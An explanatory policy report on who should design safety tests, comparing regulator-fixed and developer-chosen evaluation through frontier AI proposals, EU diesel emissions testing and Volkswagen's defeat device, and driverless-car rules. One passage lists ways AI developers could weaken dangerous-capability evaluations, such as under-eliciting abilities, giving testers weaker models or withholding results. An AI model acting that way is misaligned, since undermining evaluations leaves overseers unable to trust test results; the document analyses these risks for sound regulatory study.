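# Who chooses the safety tests: developer-chosen evaluation and regulator-specified test methods

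## Four decisions behind every safety test

In most countries, a company may not sell a new car, medicine or aircraft until someone has shown that it is acceptably safe. Much of the proof comes from tests, so the law has to settle who designs them. A regulator can write one procedure and apply it to every firm's product, which is called a regulator-specified test. Or it can let each firm assemble its own evidence from simulations, controlled tests, field trials and audits, a combination called the firm's validation mix. Regulators of cars, medicines and banks have tried both approaches for decades, usually in combination.

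Lawmakers now face the same choice for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. California and New York have passed laws that require developers of these models to publish how they evaluate catastrophic risks, and several proposals would go further. The proposals agree that models need testing but differ on who should control it. In June 2026 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, proposed that a US government office, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, evaluate frontier models before release but have no power to block them. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, Khan (2026) objects that agreed methods do not yet exist for the risks in question, and that the office would develop them together with the firms it measures. Eight days after OpenAI's proposal, its rival Anthropic published *Policy on the AI Exponential*, under which developers would test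 their own models, an independent evaluator would review the work, and the government could block a dangerous release. Rubio-Licht (2026) reports in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* that by September, leaders from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing an industry body that would do the testing itself.

### Method, pass mark, tester, follow-up

These plans are hard to compare because "testing" covers four decisions, and different people can make each of them.

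Someone chooses the test method, which sets what to measure and under which conditions. For a car's exhaust, the method specifies a speed profile, a temperature and a measuring instrument. For an AI model, it might specify a set of questions about making pathogens, how many attempts the model gets, and whether testers first remove its trained tendency to refuse.

Someone sets the pass mark, the result a product must reach regardless of who chose the test method. It can be exact or loose. *Performance-Based Regulation* (Coglianese, Nash and Olmstead, 2003), a summary of a workshop of US officials and academics, gives the example of plants beside a railway. A rule can require that the plants not become a fire hazard, or that they stay at least three feet from the track. An inspector can check the distance with a tape measure but has to use judgement to decide whether the plants are a fire hazard.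 *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) finds that the governments it covers have converged on requiring tests, but most do not address what counts as passing. Without a pass mark, whoever reads the results has to decide whether they are good enough.

One decision is who runs the test. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) argues for outside testers because thousands of people are willing to probe AI models, far more than any developer employs, and they have more varied backgrounds and no commercial tie to the company. But they need the company's permission and access to the model, which gives the company some say over who does the testing and what they can test. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* also warns that a badly designed system of outside assessors could do more to protect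 AI companies than the public. A middle course is the confirmatory test, which the regulator runs or commissions to check the developer's own evidence.

Another decision is whether anyone checks the results after release. Volkswagen's diesel cars passed their laboratory emissions test for nearly seven years while polluting far above the limit on the road. *What Volkswagen Reveals about the Limits of Performance-Based Regulation*, by the legal scholar Cary Coglianese in The Regulatory Review, notes that regulators discovered this only because a small non-profit paid a university researcher to test two of the cars on the road.

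Legal systems combine these decisions in a few standard ways. Under type approval, a government authority approves a vehicle model before the maker may sell it. Under self-certification, the manufacturer declares that its product complies, and the regulator checks afterwards. Both can use the same fixed test, but they differ in who certifies compliance and when. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a product is acceptably safe for a stated use. The firm writes it and so largely chooses the method, and the regulator has to judge an argument where it might otherwise have checked a numerical result.

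A safety case also puts the burden of proof on the firm, but people disagree about whether AI developers should bear it. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) contrasts two positions. Righetti looks for tests that would convince policymakers that a model is dangerous, which assumes that those worried about the model must prove the danger. Miotti and Wasil want developers to supply "affirmative evidence of safety", as firms in other high-risk industries do. They concede that developers cannot meet the ideal version of this demand, which would include proving that they understand how a system reaches its conclusions.

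### What the rule fixes

Rules also differ in whether they govern what a firm does, what it produces or how it plans, a distinction Coglianese and Lazer (2003) draw in *Management-Based Regulation*. Prescriptive regulation, which they call "technology-based", specifies how a firm must build, do or test something. Outcome-based regulation, which they call "performance-based", specifies the result and lets the firm choose how to achieve it. Management-based regulation requires a firm to plan, document and audit how it controls risk.

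Meat inspection is an example of the last kind. American inspectors traditionally checked carcasses by sight and smell, which easily misses bacteria. In 1996 the Department of Agriculture added a requirement that each plant analyse its own process, find the points where it can control contamination, choose its own limit for each point and keep records. The plant doesn't need its plan approved in advance, but inspectors may read the records and take their own samples.

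Coglianese and Lazer argue that outcome-based rules work well where government can measure results cheaply, because each firm finds its own cheapest way to achieve them. Prescriptive rules work well where firms are similar and their technology is stable, because one good solution fits them all. Management-based rules are for industries where neither is true. Frontier AI looks like one of those, since its techniques change quickly and, as Khan points out, nobody has an accepted way to measure the risk that a system escapes its developers' control. Management-based rules make firms plan, but a firm may plan and then do nothing. Massachusetts, for example, requires heavy users of toxic chemicals to write plans for using less, but does not require them to follow the plans.

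None of these labels settles who controls the test, because a rule can be outcome-based in its goal and prescriptive in how the regulator checks it. An exhaust limit, a standard example of an outcome-based rule, lets the carmaker choose whether to retune the engine, shrink the car or fit a filter. But the regulator still has to find out whether a given car meets the limit, so it sets one test for all carmakers. *The Law of the Test* (2017) therefore equates the outcome that such a rule requires with "the passing of a test". Similarly, a nuclear power rule may set only an overall level of safety but require the operator to predict it with a highly specified modelling method. According to Coglianese, Nash and Olmstead, this could bring back many of the problems of prescriptive rules.

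### Two ways to pass with a bad product

Once a test result decides whether a firm may sell its product, the firm has a reason to improve the result in the cheapest way. Gaming means improving the measured result without making the real improvement the rule was meant to produce. It is an example of Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in the 1970s that statistical relationships tend to break down once policymakers use them for control. The popular version is that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

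Firms can game a standard without committing fraud. The Regulatory Review's *On the Pitfalls of Performance Standards*, also by Coglianese, separates outright evasion like Volkswagen's from "teaching to the test", where a firm obeys the letter of the rule in whatever way suits it best. The essay also describes a failure that involved no bad faith. American regulators required medicine containers that children could not open, but adults struggled with them too, and some left the bottles open, which made poisoning more likely.

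A small calculation shows what can go wrong with a fixed test. Suppose a product fails 10 times per 1,000 uses, in all conditions. The regulator's test covers 20% of the conditions in which people use it. The firm knows exactly which 20%, works on those, and gets failures there down to 2 per 1,000. Elsewhere nothing changes. The test shows 2. The rate that users actually meet is

0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 10 = 8.4 per 1,000.

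The measured improvement is 80%, but the real one is 16%. The same engineering changes could even make the product worse. If they push failures in the untested conditions above 12 per 1,000, the overall failure rate will be higher than when the firm started, while the test will still show 2 failures per 1,000.

American air bags had a similar problem. The mandated crash test used dummies the size of an average adult man. Air bags that passed it protected many people but killed children and smaller adults in otherwise minor accidents, because they deployed at speeds meant for a man's body. Regulators later required dummies of several sizes.

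Free choice fails differently. Suppose a bad product has a 5% chance of wrongly passing any one test, and ten such tests exist, with errors independent of one another. The firm runs all ten and reports the best result. The chance that the bad product fails every one of them is 0.95 multiplied by itself ten times, about 0.60. So the chance of at least one false pass is

1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.40.

Across ten independent tests, each with a 5% risk of error, the risk of at least one error is 40%, even though every number the firm hands over is true. With twenty tests, the risk is 64%. Real tests of one product tend to share some of their errors, which lowers these figures, but a firm that can vary the settings of each test has far more than ten tries.

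AI adds a complication because developers want low scores on tests for dangerous abilities, so a weak test suits them. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists ways a company could exploit this: making little effort to draw out the dangerous ability, giving outside testers a weaker version of the model, not running the relevant tests, or not reporting key results. Firms can also misjudge their results without intending to deceive anyone. One participant in the workshop that Coglianese, Nash and Olmstead describe worried about "legitimate self-delusion", in which firms interpret their own models and data more generously than a disinterested outsider would.

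Most of the remedies lie in the other three decisions. If the firm must name its test before running it, the chance of a false pass returns to 5%. If the firm still picks the best of ten, but the regulator then runs one independent confirmatory test with the same 5% error, the chance of a false pass drops from 40% to 2%. For the narrow fixed test, the obvious fix is to draw the conditions at random from the whole range of use. Follow-up after release would also reveal the problem. Based on the test, the regulator would expect 2 failures in the first 1,000 uses, but about 8 would occur. If the true rate were 2 in 1,000, eight or more failures would occur by chance in only about one in a thousand such samples.

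Counting failures works only when they are frequent enough to count. For rare catastrophes such as reactor meltdowns, the regulator has to rely on predictions, usually from models. A firm's choice of method matters most in these cases and is hardest to check.

### The argument for each side

The case for letting developers choose is that they understand their own products better than any regulator can, especially when the technology is new. A fixed test reflects only what the regulator understood when writing it. Hadfield and Clark (2026), in *Regulatory Markets*, use the term "technical deficit" for governments' difficulty in turning legal demands into technical ones quickly enough. (Jack Clark works at Anthropic, which has an obvious stake.) They argue that AI makes the deficit worse because people use general-purpose systems in ways that even the designers did not foresee. In the worked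 example, a test that covered 2% of conditions instead of 20% would leave the true failure rate at 9.84, barely below where it began.

Letting firms choose their tests also encourages innovation. Under a fixed test, a firm that invents a better way of finding faults gains nothing from it, and may uncover faults that are awkward for the firm. Firms that can choose are able to try out rival methods, and the regulator can learn from the good ones. *From Principles to Rules*, a paper on frontier AI, makes a similar argument. It says specific rules are easier to enforce but go out of date and encourage box-ticking, so it recommends starting with broad principles under close oversight and adding specific rules over time. This recommendation partly assumes that developers are best placed to improve safety practices.

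The argument that prescription holds back innovation is often weaker against fixed tests than its supporters suppose. It usually concerns rules that mandate a product, such as one kind of filter, and so end the search for a better one. A fixed exhaust test leaves manufacturers free to improve the filter, but it holds back new ways of testing and any product so unusual that the test does not fit it. These limits are probably tolerable in an industry whose products change slowly, but they could be serious for AI.

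Supporters of regulator-specified tests accept that firms know more, but question what firms will do with that knowledge. Coglianese and Lazer observe that firms lack the motive to pay for social goals or to reveal what they know. A firm that picks the method, runs the test and writes the report controls all the evidence against itself, and the 40% calculation shows how little dishonesty it then needs. A common test lets regulators and buyers compare products, and it stops a firm from choosing whichever method makes its product look best. Some small firms also prefer a common test, because working out how to prove safety costs money. The diesel engine makers studied in *The Law of the Test* used their freedom to innovate by programming engines to behave one way in the test and another way on the road.

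There is also a political objection, because technical standards contain choices about values, such as how much danger to accept for a given benefit. Hadfield and Clark call it a "democratic deficit" when industry makes those choices instead of people who answer to voters. The objection applies most strongly to the pass mark. A government could decide what failure rate is acceptable and leave the measuring to engineers. Hadfield and Clark propose roughly this division, in which the state sets the outcomes and licensed private regulators compete to devise the methods.

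Either arrangement can end with the industry in charge. In regulatory capture, a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees instead of the public. The idea owes most to the economist George Stigler, who argued in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) that industries generally acquire regulation and shape it for their own benefit, above all to keep new rivals out. In the early 1930s, for instance, Texas and Louisiana let a truck carry 14,000 pounds if it served a single railway station, but only 7,000 if it served two or more and so competed with the trains.

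Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*, point out that Stigler's article never uses the phrase "regulatory capture", and they consider its boldest claim exaggerated. Stigler found heavier trucks in states with longer rail hauls, but the same pattern would appear if those states had fewer people for heavy trucks to endanger. Within a few years of the article, the United States also deregulated airlines and trucking, which captured regulators would have been expected to prevent.

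The idea still holds as a warning despite these objections, and it applies to both ways of choosing tests. A costly mandatory test can shut out newcomers. Khan likens the audits and evaluations in OpenAI's plan to a tollbooth that a startup reaches just as it gets to the frontier. A regulator that accepts each firm's own methods needs the firms to explain them, and a body that keeps revising its standards is, in Khan's words, "continuously open to influence by the most technically capable party before it".

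There is little evidence on which approach works better. Coglianese, Nash and Olmstead looked for systematic studies comparing outcome-based rules with the alternatives. They asked their workshop participants, searched the academic literature and wrote to a worldwide mailing list, but found none. Fourteen years later, *The Law of the Test* still described the performance of such rules in practice as "virtually unstudied". The remaining evidence comes from the history of particular industries, and the paper examines diesel exhaust.

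## Car emissions: a fixed laboratory test

Europe has limited car exhaust emissions since 1970, and from the start the rules prescribed the test as well as the limit. Under this system, called type approval, a certificate from one country's authority lets a carmaker sell the model throughout the European Union. In 2000 the EU gave diesel cars their own limit for nitrogen oxides (NOx), gases that harm people's lungs and help to form smog. Cars had to meet it in a test called the New European Driving Cycle (NEDC), which regulators began to replace only in 2017.

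### Twenty minutes on a roller

Cockerill (2026), in *Various Claimants v Mercedes-Benz Group AG and Others*, an English judgment on diesel cars, sets out the procedure. Preparation starts at least six hours before any measurement. A driver drives the car three times through the faster part of the cycle, then leaves it in a room at 20 to 30°C until its oil and coolant are within two degrees of the room's temperature. The driver then runs the car on a roller, a treadmill that imitates the resistance of a road, while following a speed line on a monitor.

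In the city part, the driver goes up to 15 km/h, then 32, then 50, with stops in between. The driver does this four times, taking 195 seconds each time. In the motorway part, the driver holds 70, 50, 70 and 100 km/h in turn, briefly touches 120 and brakes to a standstill, all in 400 seconds. The whole test covers 11 km in just under 20 minutes. Even at the test's hardest acceleration, a car would need 33 seconds to reach 100 km/h.

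A bag collects the exhaust. Technicians divide the weight of NOx by the distance driven, then multiply by two factors, one for the extra pollution when the soot filter cleans itself and one for wear over 160,000 km. The carmaker supplies key inputs for both. A car had to emit less than 180 milligrams of NOx per kilometre under Euro 5, the EU standard that applied to most of the cars discussed here, and less than 80 under its successor, Euro 6. The test also produces the car's official fuel consumption and carbon dioxide (CO2) figures.

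A fixed laboratory test is repeatable and treats every manufacturer alike. In 1997, however, a committee of the European Parliament complained that the test began at room temperature, even though most trips in towns were under 3 km and never got the engine as warm as in the laboratory. "Manufacturers will of course design their vehicles to meet the test cycle," the committee wrote. The lawmakers who set the Euro 5 and Euro 6 limits in 2007 asked the European Commission, the EU's executive, to keep the cycle under review and to consider measuring cars' emissions with portable instruments.

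### Flattering a car within the rules

Before a car goes on the roller, technicians measure the resistance it meets on a real road by letting it coast and recording how quickly it slows down. A car that rolls more easily gets a lower resistance setting on the roller, and so a lower fuel consumption figure. Reynaert and Sallee (2021), in *Who Benefits When Firms Game Corrective Policies?*, describe how carmakers exploited this by taping over seams in the bodywork, taking off side mirrors and roof racks, over-inflating the tyres and removing optional equipment to make the car lighter. Carmakers could also tune the engine to be especially efficient at the exact speeds and accelerations of the test cycle. European rules did not expressly forbid modified test cars, while American rules were much more explicit about them.

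Carmakers had little reason to do this before 2007, because no European policy depended directly on the fuel figure. That year the EU announced a limit on the average CO2 emissions of each manufacturer's new cars, which it enforced from 2012 and tightened until 2015. No carmaker met the limit when the EU announced it. If they had left their cars unchanged, they would have faced an average fine of €1,250 per car. France, Germany, Spain and the Netherlands also began to tax cars based on their CO2 figures.

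Reynaert and Sallee, two economists, wanted to know what happened to the figure once money depended on it, a direct test of Goodhart's law. They used records from a Dutch fuel-card company, whose customers mostly drive cars provided by their employers. At each fill-up the driver swipes the card and types in the odometer reading, so the company knows both the litres bought and the kilometres driven. After discarding unreliable entries, the economists had 24 million fill-ups by about 266,000 drivers in more than 2,500 types of car. For each car they calculated

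gap = (road consumption − official consumption) ÷ official consumption.

A car with an official figure of 4 litres per 100 km that really uses 6 has a gap of 50%.

On-road fuel consumption exceeded the official figure by about 12% to 20% for models released between 1998 and 2006, and by almost 55% for 2014 models. Official consumption fell from 6.2 litres per 100 km in 2006 to under 4 in 2014, while on-road consumption fell only from 6.5 litres in 2008 to 5.9. Reynaert and Sallee estimate that about 65% of the official improvement since the policies began was false. Extrapolating to all of Europe and valuing a ton of carbon at $40, they estimate that the missing carbon savings were worth $1.2 billion a year from 2010 to 2014.

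People with company cars may drive differently from everyone else, since their employers pay for the fuel. This could explain a high gap but not a rising one, unless their driving got steadily worse. The economists also allowed for the model, the season, the distance driven and the age of the car. Allowing for age made the most difference, but it only cut the estimated rise by 2014 from about 41 percentage points to 34. People may also drive less carefully when a car is cheap to run, but then the gap should have grown faster for diesels, and it did not.

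The fuel-card data can't show what anyone did to a test car, and Reynaert and Sallee call their evidence suggestive, but it is hard to explain unless carmakers were gaming the test. The gap rose at all ten of the brands they compared, and the spread between models barely changed, as expected if carmakers had found tricks that work on any test car. The smaller gap before 2007 is harder to interpret, because carmakers may already have been gaming the test to impress buyers, or the test cycle may have been a poor match for Dutch driving.

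### Why buyers came out ahead

A false fuel figure leads buyers to choose the wrong car and to pay more for it because it looks cheap to run. But complying honestly with the CO2 rule would also have cost buyers money, because carmakers would have had to raise the prices of inefficient cars to get people to buy efficient ones.

Reynaert and Sallee simulated this trade-off in the Dutch market of 2007, assuming that buyers fully believed the official figures. Without a CO2 rule, gaming that cut the official figures by 5% cost buyers €24 per household. Under a rule requiring a 5% cut, the same gaming left buyers €215 better off, because they gained €232 from lower prices and lost €17 by choosing the wrong car.

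The result depends on how much honest compliance would have added to car prices. In the main simulation, it raises the median price of a car by €1,860. The economists also tried a version in which carmakers could add fuel-saving technology as cheaply as engineers working for the EU had estimated. In that version, gaming the test cost buyers €375 per household, because the technology they did not get would have saved them more in fuel than it added to the price.

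The calculation also leaves out effects on the climate. In the main simulation, gaming raised sales by 4.6% and emissions per car by 6.3% compared with honest compliance. Buyers gained because carmakers evaded a rule whose benefits go largely to future generations and people outside Europe.

The simulation also helps to explain why every brand gamed the test. Under the CO2 rule, a firm that games the test while its rivals stay honest raises its profits by 38%, before counting the cost of gaming. A firm that stays honest while all its rivals game the test loses 16%. Without the rule, the gain would be 20% and the loss 10%, so the rule increased the profit that firms give up by staying honest.

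### Volkswagen's switch

Volkswagen's fraud concerned NOx, which a diesel engine makes when fuel burns hot with plenty of oxygen. Carmakers can reduce NOx by sending some of the exhaust back into the cylinders to cool the burning, or by treating the gas in the exhaust pipe, for instance by injecting a urea solution sold as AdBlue. Both methods give carmakers a reason to turn them down when emissions aren't being measured. Recirculating exhaust uses more fuel and can clog the engine with soot. AdBlue runs out, and carmakers did not want drivers to have to refill it between services.

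An engine's computer already receives enough data to detect a laboratory test. According to the notice that the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) sent Volkswagen in September 2015, the company's software checked the steering wheel's position, the speed, the air pressure and how long the engine had been running. During a test on rollers, the wheels turn but nobody steers. When the readings resembled a test, the engine used its clean setting. Otherwise it used a setting that emitted 10 to 40 times as much NOx as the rules allowed. In European cars, the software compared the car's progress with the speed curve of the NEDC and changed the setting when the two diverged.

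The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a non-profit research group, paid for the road tests that exposed the software. A team at West Virginia University drove diesels on American roads with a portable analyser in the boot. The ICCT expected to show that diesels sold in America were cleaner than those sold in Europe, which would have helped its case for stricter enforcement in Europe. Instead, a Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the American limit and a Passat 5 to 20 times. The team also tested a BMW that mostly stayed within the limit, showing that clean diesels were possible.

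The team published its results in 2014. For more than a year Volkswagen blamed technical faults and recalled cars for an update that did not solve the problem. It confessed after regulators threatened to withhold approval for its 2016 models. Digi.no's *Bilprodusenter vant første runde i stor diesel-rettssak*, a Norwegian news report, reports that 11 million cars had the software and that Volkswagen's fines and compensation have so far cost it more than €32 billion.

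The laboratory test also left carmakers little reward for making cars cleaner than it required. A diesel that was clean in all weathers got the same certificate as one that was clean only in the laboratory, and buyers could not tell them apart. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for colluding with Daimler, the maker of Mercedes cars, over the size of AdBlue tanks. Daimler was not fined because it had reported the cartel. The Commission found that the companies had the technology to clean exhaust beyond what the law required and had agreed not to compete on it.

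### Taking the test onto the road

The EU was already preparing a road test when the scandal broke. Under the Real Driving Emissions procedure, testers attach a portable analyser to the exhaust and drive in ordinary traffic. The rules fix the shares of city, country and motorway driving but not the speed at each moment, so a carmaker can't tune an engine to a sequence it knows in advance. Carmakers had to report results from April 2016, and new models had to pass from September 2017. At about the same time, regulators replaced the NEDC with another laboratory test, the Worldwide Harmonised Light Vehicles Test Procedure (WLTP). It runs longer and at higher speeds, and it accounts for the optional equipment that manufacturers used to strip out.

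| | NEDC | WLTP | Real Driving Emissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place | Roller | Roller | Public road |
| Length | 11 km, about 20 minutes | 23 km, 30 minutes | At least 48 km, 90 to 120 minutes |
| Top speed | 120 km/h | 131 km/h | Normally up to 145 km/h |
| Hardest acceleration | 0.83 m/s² | 1.58 m/s² | Depends on traffic |
| Temperature | 20 to 30°C | 23°C, plus 14°C for CO2 | Outdoor conditions, within limits |

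The road test reduced NOx emissions from new diesels. In 2014 the ICCT found that early Euro 6 diesels emitted about seven times the limit on the road on average, or roughly 560 milligrams per kilometre. Even the lenient first stage of the new test allowed only 168 milligrams per kilometre on an approved trip, and diesels approved under it proved far cleaner in everyday driving than their predecessors. They achieved this mostly with AdBlue systems, which carmakers could already build.

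But the road test does not set a limit for CO2, so the official CO2 figure still comes from the laboratory. For petrol and diesel cars, the WLTP seems to have narrowed the gap. electrive's *ICCT study finds high CO₂ emissions from modern plug-in hybrids*, a trade-press report on a study published in June 2026, gives an average gap of 20% for conventional cars registered between 2021 and 2023. The ICCT worked mostly from the on-board fuel meters of eight million cars, so its figure is not strictly comparable with the Dutch one, but it is well below 55%.

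Plug-in hybrids, which have both an engine and a battery that drivers can charge from the mains, did much worse. Their road emissions exceeded the official figure by 265% for 2021 cars and 400% for 2023 cars. For Mercedes, the largest maker of plug-in hybrids in Europe over that period, the gap rose from 329% to 614%.

### When the formula is wrong

Most of the problem lies in a number called the utility factor, the share of its distance that a plug-in hybrid supposedly drives on electricity. Testers measure the car's emissions with a charged battery and with an empty one, then use the utility factor to weigh the two. Suppose a car emits nothing when running on its battery and 160 grams of CO2 per kilometre on its engine. If the rules assume that people drive it electrically 85% of the time, its official figure is

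0.15 × 160 = 24 grams per kilometre.

If they actually do so 25% of the time, it emits

0.75 × 160 = 120 grams per kilometre.

That is five times the official figure, even though every laboratory measurement was correct. The ICCT also attributes the gap to the engine, which often runs while the car is supposedly driving on electricity, and to the extra weight of two power systems.

Manipulating a test and writing a wrong assumption into it both produce a figure that is too low, but they need different remedies. When a carmaker tapes up a test car or programs an engine to recognise the laboratory roller, the car behaves differently in the test than on the road. An inspector can discover this by testing an ordinary car, and the regulator can forbid or punish the trick. With a plug-in hybrid, the test car may be identical to the one in the showroom and the technicians may have followed every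 instruction, so only records of how people drive can expose the wrong assumption. Nobody has broken a rule in that case, so the remedy is for lawmakers to change the assumed number.

Carmakers can still take advantage of a wrong assumption in the formula. It assumes that cars with a longer electric range are driven more on electricity, so a bigger battery lowers the official emissions figure even if the owner never plugs the car in.

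The wrong figure also counts towards the EU's climate targets. The ICCT estimates that plug-in hybrids registered between 2021 and 2025 account for about 100 million tonnes of CO2 that official figures leave out. Between 2018 and 2023, official emissions of all new cars fell by 28%, while their emissions on the road fell by 15%, and by 1% for cars with combustion engines.

### What counts as a defeat device

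Some cases fall between cheating by the carmaker and a flaw in the test. The NEDC took place at 20 to 30°C, and many diesels controlled NOx well at those temperatures but less well in the cold. Their software did not need to detect the test for this to happen. Carmakers said that recirculating exhaust in cold weather damages engines, while car owners said they had bought cars designed for the laboratory test.

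EU law bans "defeat devices", a term legislators adopted from American law in the late 1990s. Bernd Lange, the member of the European Parliament who proposed the ban, later recalled that he had in mind American truck engines of the early 1990s that detected when they were being tested. A defeat device is any part of the design that senses something such as temperature or speed to change how the emission controls work, and that makes them less effective in conditions a driver can reasonably expect in normal use. The law makes exceptions for protecting the engine and driving safely, for starting the engine, and for conditions that the test substantially includes.

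The EU Court of Justice interprets "defeat device" broadly. In *GSMB Invest*, a 2022 case about a Volkswagen, the car's software kept the NOx controls fully working only between 15 and 33°C and below 1,000 metres. The court held that this was a defeat device because colder weather and higher roads are normal in the EU. It added that a carmaker could not rely on the exception for engine protection if the device would have to operate for most of the year.

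On 10 July 2026 the English High Court chose a much narrower reading. About 1.6 million owners had sued many carmakers, and the court examined 20 sample cars made by Mercedes, Ford, Renault, Nissan and Peugeot-Citroën. The owners alleged about 40 devices in all, none the same as Volkswagen's. The High Court's *Pan-NOx Diesel Emissions Group Litigation* (2026), a summary of the judgment, records that both sides agreed that the cars did not have to meet the emission limits outside the test. They disagreed on how much worse a car could lawfully perform on the road than in the laboratory.

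Cockerill thought both sides went too far. Under the owners' argument, a device that slightly reduced exhaust recirculation for a moment at −10°C would be illegal, and so would nearly every diesel of that generation. Some carmakers' arguments would have come close to giving them "carte blanche" as long as a car passed the test. She decided that a defeat device must sense some feature of the test and have the purpose of making the emission controls work better when it detects that feature. The owners could not win just by showing that the controls worked less well on the road.

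The wording of the ban partly supports both sides. It refers to a device that acts "for the purpose of" changing the emission controls, which the carmakers could read as requiring an intention to treat the test differently. But it also refers to conditions in normal use, and the same regulation requires carmakers to limit emissions effectively in normal use throughout a car's life. Cockerill herself says that the exception for conditions included in the test makes sense only if the ban reaches beyond the test cycle. That seems to favour the broader reading, at least in part.

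Only two kinds of device failed Cockerill's test. One, in a Mercedes, changed how the engine's cooling system worked. It operated in the conditions of the NEDC, on a timer set to last slightly longer than the test. The other, in two Peugeot-Citroën cars, split the fuel injection into two parts under conditions that matched the fastest section of the NEDC. In a road test it operated for one second. The law firm Leigh Day (2026), which represents many of the owners, points out that Cockerill was not persuaded that the Mercedes device affected the test car's NOx emissions. Its purpose made it illegal, although other devices that did raise emissions were legal because they did not have that purpose.

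Cockerill could depart from the EU court because its rulings since Brexit do not bind English judges. The law firm Clifford Chance's commentary, *"Dieselgate" Group Litigation*, reports that she thought *GSMB Invest* was poorly reasoned and rested on a factual mistake by the court that had referred the case. On her own reading, three of the 20 cars contained at least one illegal device. On a broader reading, which she also considered, most of the alleged devices would still have been legal, but 12 of the cars would have contained at least one illegal device, according to the owners' lawyers.

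The owners did win the right to sue for damages over an illegal device. In August a second judge allowed the compensation trial to go ahead against Mercedes but paused it for the other manufacturers while the owners sought to appeal (Constable, 2026, *Various Claimants v Mercedes-Benz Group AG and Others*). Mercedes argued that motorists had not lost any money (Law360, *Mercedes Says It Owes Dieselgate Customers Nothing*). The carmakers asked for more than £120 million towards their legal costs (Law360, *Carmakers Seek £120M In Interim Costs After Dieselgate Win*).

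Cockerill refused permission to appeal on 8 October, according to Claims Journal's *UK Court Refuses Permission to Appeal in Diesel Emissions Suits Against Carmakers* (2026). The owners would now have to ask the Court of Appeal directly, which their lawyers say they intend to do. Unless that court disagrees with her, software that would probably be illegal in Germany or France remains legal in England.

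### Who shaped the test

Carmakers paid the laboratories that ran the NEDC. The laboratories were nominally independent companies, but Reynaert and Sallee doubt that they had much incentive to protect the integrity of the test. Carmakers could also choose which country's authority to apply to, since approval in one country was valid in all of them. National authorities that earned fees from approvals therefore had a reason to be lenient. Since September 2020, the Commission has been able to run its own confirmatory tests and fine manufacturers up to €30,000 per car.

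Industry pressure is clearest in the case of the road test. Portable analysers are less accurate than laboratory ones, so the EU allowed cars to emit up to a set multiple of the limit. In October 2015, weeks after the Volkswagen scandal broke, the Commission proposed a multiple of 1.6. The carmakers' association argued for a higher one, and the committee of national governments that had to approve the rule settled on 2.1, falling to 1.5 from 2020. For a Euro 6 diesel, a multiple of 2.1 raised the limit from 80 to 168 milligrams per kilometre.

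Measurement error can justify only part of that, since the governments themselves accepted that 1.5 was enough to allow for the analysers. The rest gave carmakers extra time. In February 2016 the European Parliament let the deal stand, with 317 members voting for a veto and 323 against. A veto needed 376 votes, a majority of all members. Paris, Brussels and Madrid challenged the deal in court and won in 2018, but lost on appeal in 2022 because the higher court held that cities had no standing to sue. Even so, the factor fell, and has been 1.1 for new models since 2023. A wholly captured regulator would probably not have tightened it that far.

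A European Parliament inquiry into the scandal reported in 2017 that the Commission's own scientists had known for about a decade that diesels emitted far more on the road than in the laboratory. It also found that national authorities had not looked for defeat devices, although the law required them to enforce the ban. It blamed the delay in introducing the road test partly on the wish of the Commission and national governments to spare the industry after the 2008 financial crisis. The inquiry found no proof that officials had known about Volkswagen's software. Its evidence shows that regulators put the industry's costs first and did not look very hard for violations, but it does not show that carmakers controlled them.

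There is now a similar dispute over plug-in hybrids. The Commission lowered the assumed share of electric driving in 2025 and plans another correction for 2027. electrive reports that the ICCT considers the official figures still too low after the 2025 change, and that a preliminary draft in the European Parliament would suspend any further corrections.

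## Driverless cars: a safety case built by the manufacturer

A car emits exhaust continuously while running, so a laboratory can measure its pollution in twenty minutes. Fatal crashes are far rarer. In 2013 the United States had 1.09 traffic deaths per 100 million miles driven. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, calculated how far a driverless car would have to travel to show that its fatality rate was no higher.

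Suppose the car is exactly as deadly as that average. The chance that it drives n miles without a death is

(1 − 0.0000000109)ⁿ.

For 95% confidence, the distance has to be so long that such a car would complete it without a death only 5% of the time. Setting the expression equal to 0.05 and solving for n gives

n = ln 0.05 ÷ ln (1 − 0.0000000109) ≈ 275 million miles.

A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would need twelve and a half years to cover the required 275 million miles. If there were one death during the test, the required distance would rise to about 435 million miles, which would take twenty years. The test would also reject good cars, since a car that kills half as often as human drivers has only a 22% chance of covering 275 million miles without a death. The manufacturer would also have changed the software many times before the test ended.

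Less serious crashes are common enough to measure in test driving. Kalra and Paddock put the injury rate for human drivers at 77 per 100 million miles. By the same formula, driverless cars would need to drive only 3.9 million miles without causing an injury to show with 95% confidence that they are at least as safe by that measure. But a car that rarely has minor crashes may still fail in the unusual situations that kill people.

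Evidence before release therefore has to come from other sources, each with a weakness. On a closed track, engineers can stage a dangerous event such as a child running into the road, but only events that somebody thought of, and not very often. A simulation can run millions of variations, but the results are only as good as its model of sensors, brakes and people. Driving on public roads is realistic but mostly uneventful. A regulator could fix a list of track tests, as the EU did with its exhaust cycle, but manufacturers would then prepare their cars for those tests. The governments that wrote the first global rules for driverless cars mostly let each manufacturer choose its own mix of methods and use the results to argue that its cars are safe.

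### Two treaties, one set of requirements

The rules come from the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, a United Nations body in which several dozen governments agree on vehicle standards. On 24 June 2026 it adopted two instruments with the same technical requirements, because its members belong to two different treaties. UN Regulation No. 185 falls under a 1958 treaty, whose members use type approval and accept one another's approvals. The other instrument, a global technical regulation, falls under a 1998 treaty, which allows self-certification and whose members include the United States. Each member of the 1998 treaty decides through its own procedures how much of the global regulation to put into national law.

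Twelve members, including China, the EU, Japan, Russia and the United States, voted for the global text and three abstained, according to the official session report in *ADS* (2026), a page on GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that the forum also amended about 90 older regulations to fit cars without a steering wheel or pedals.

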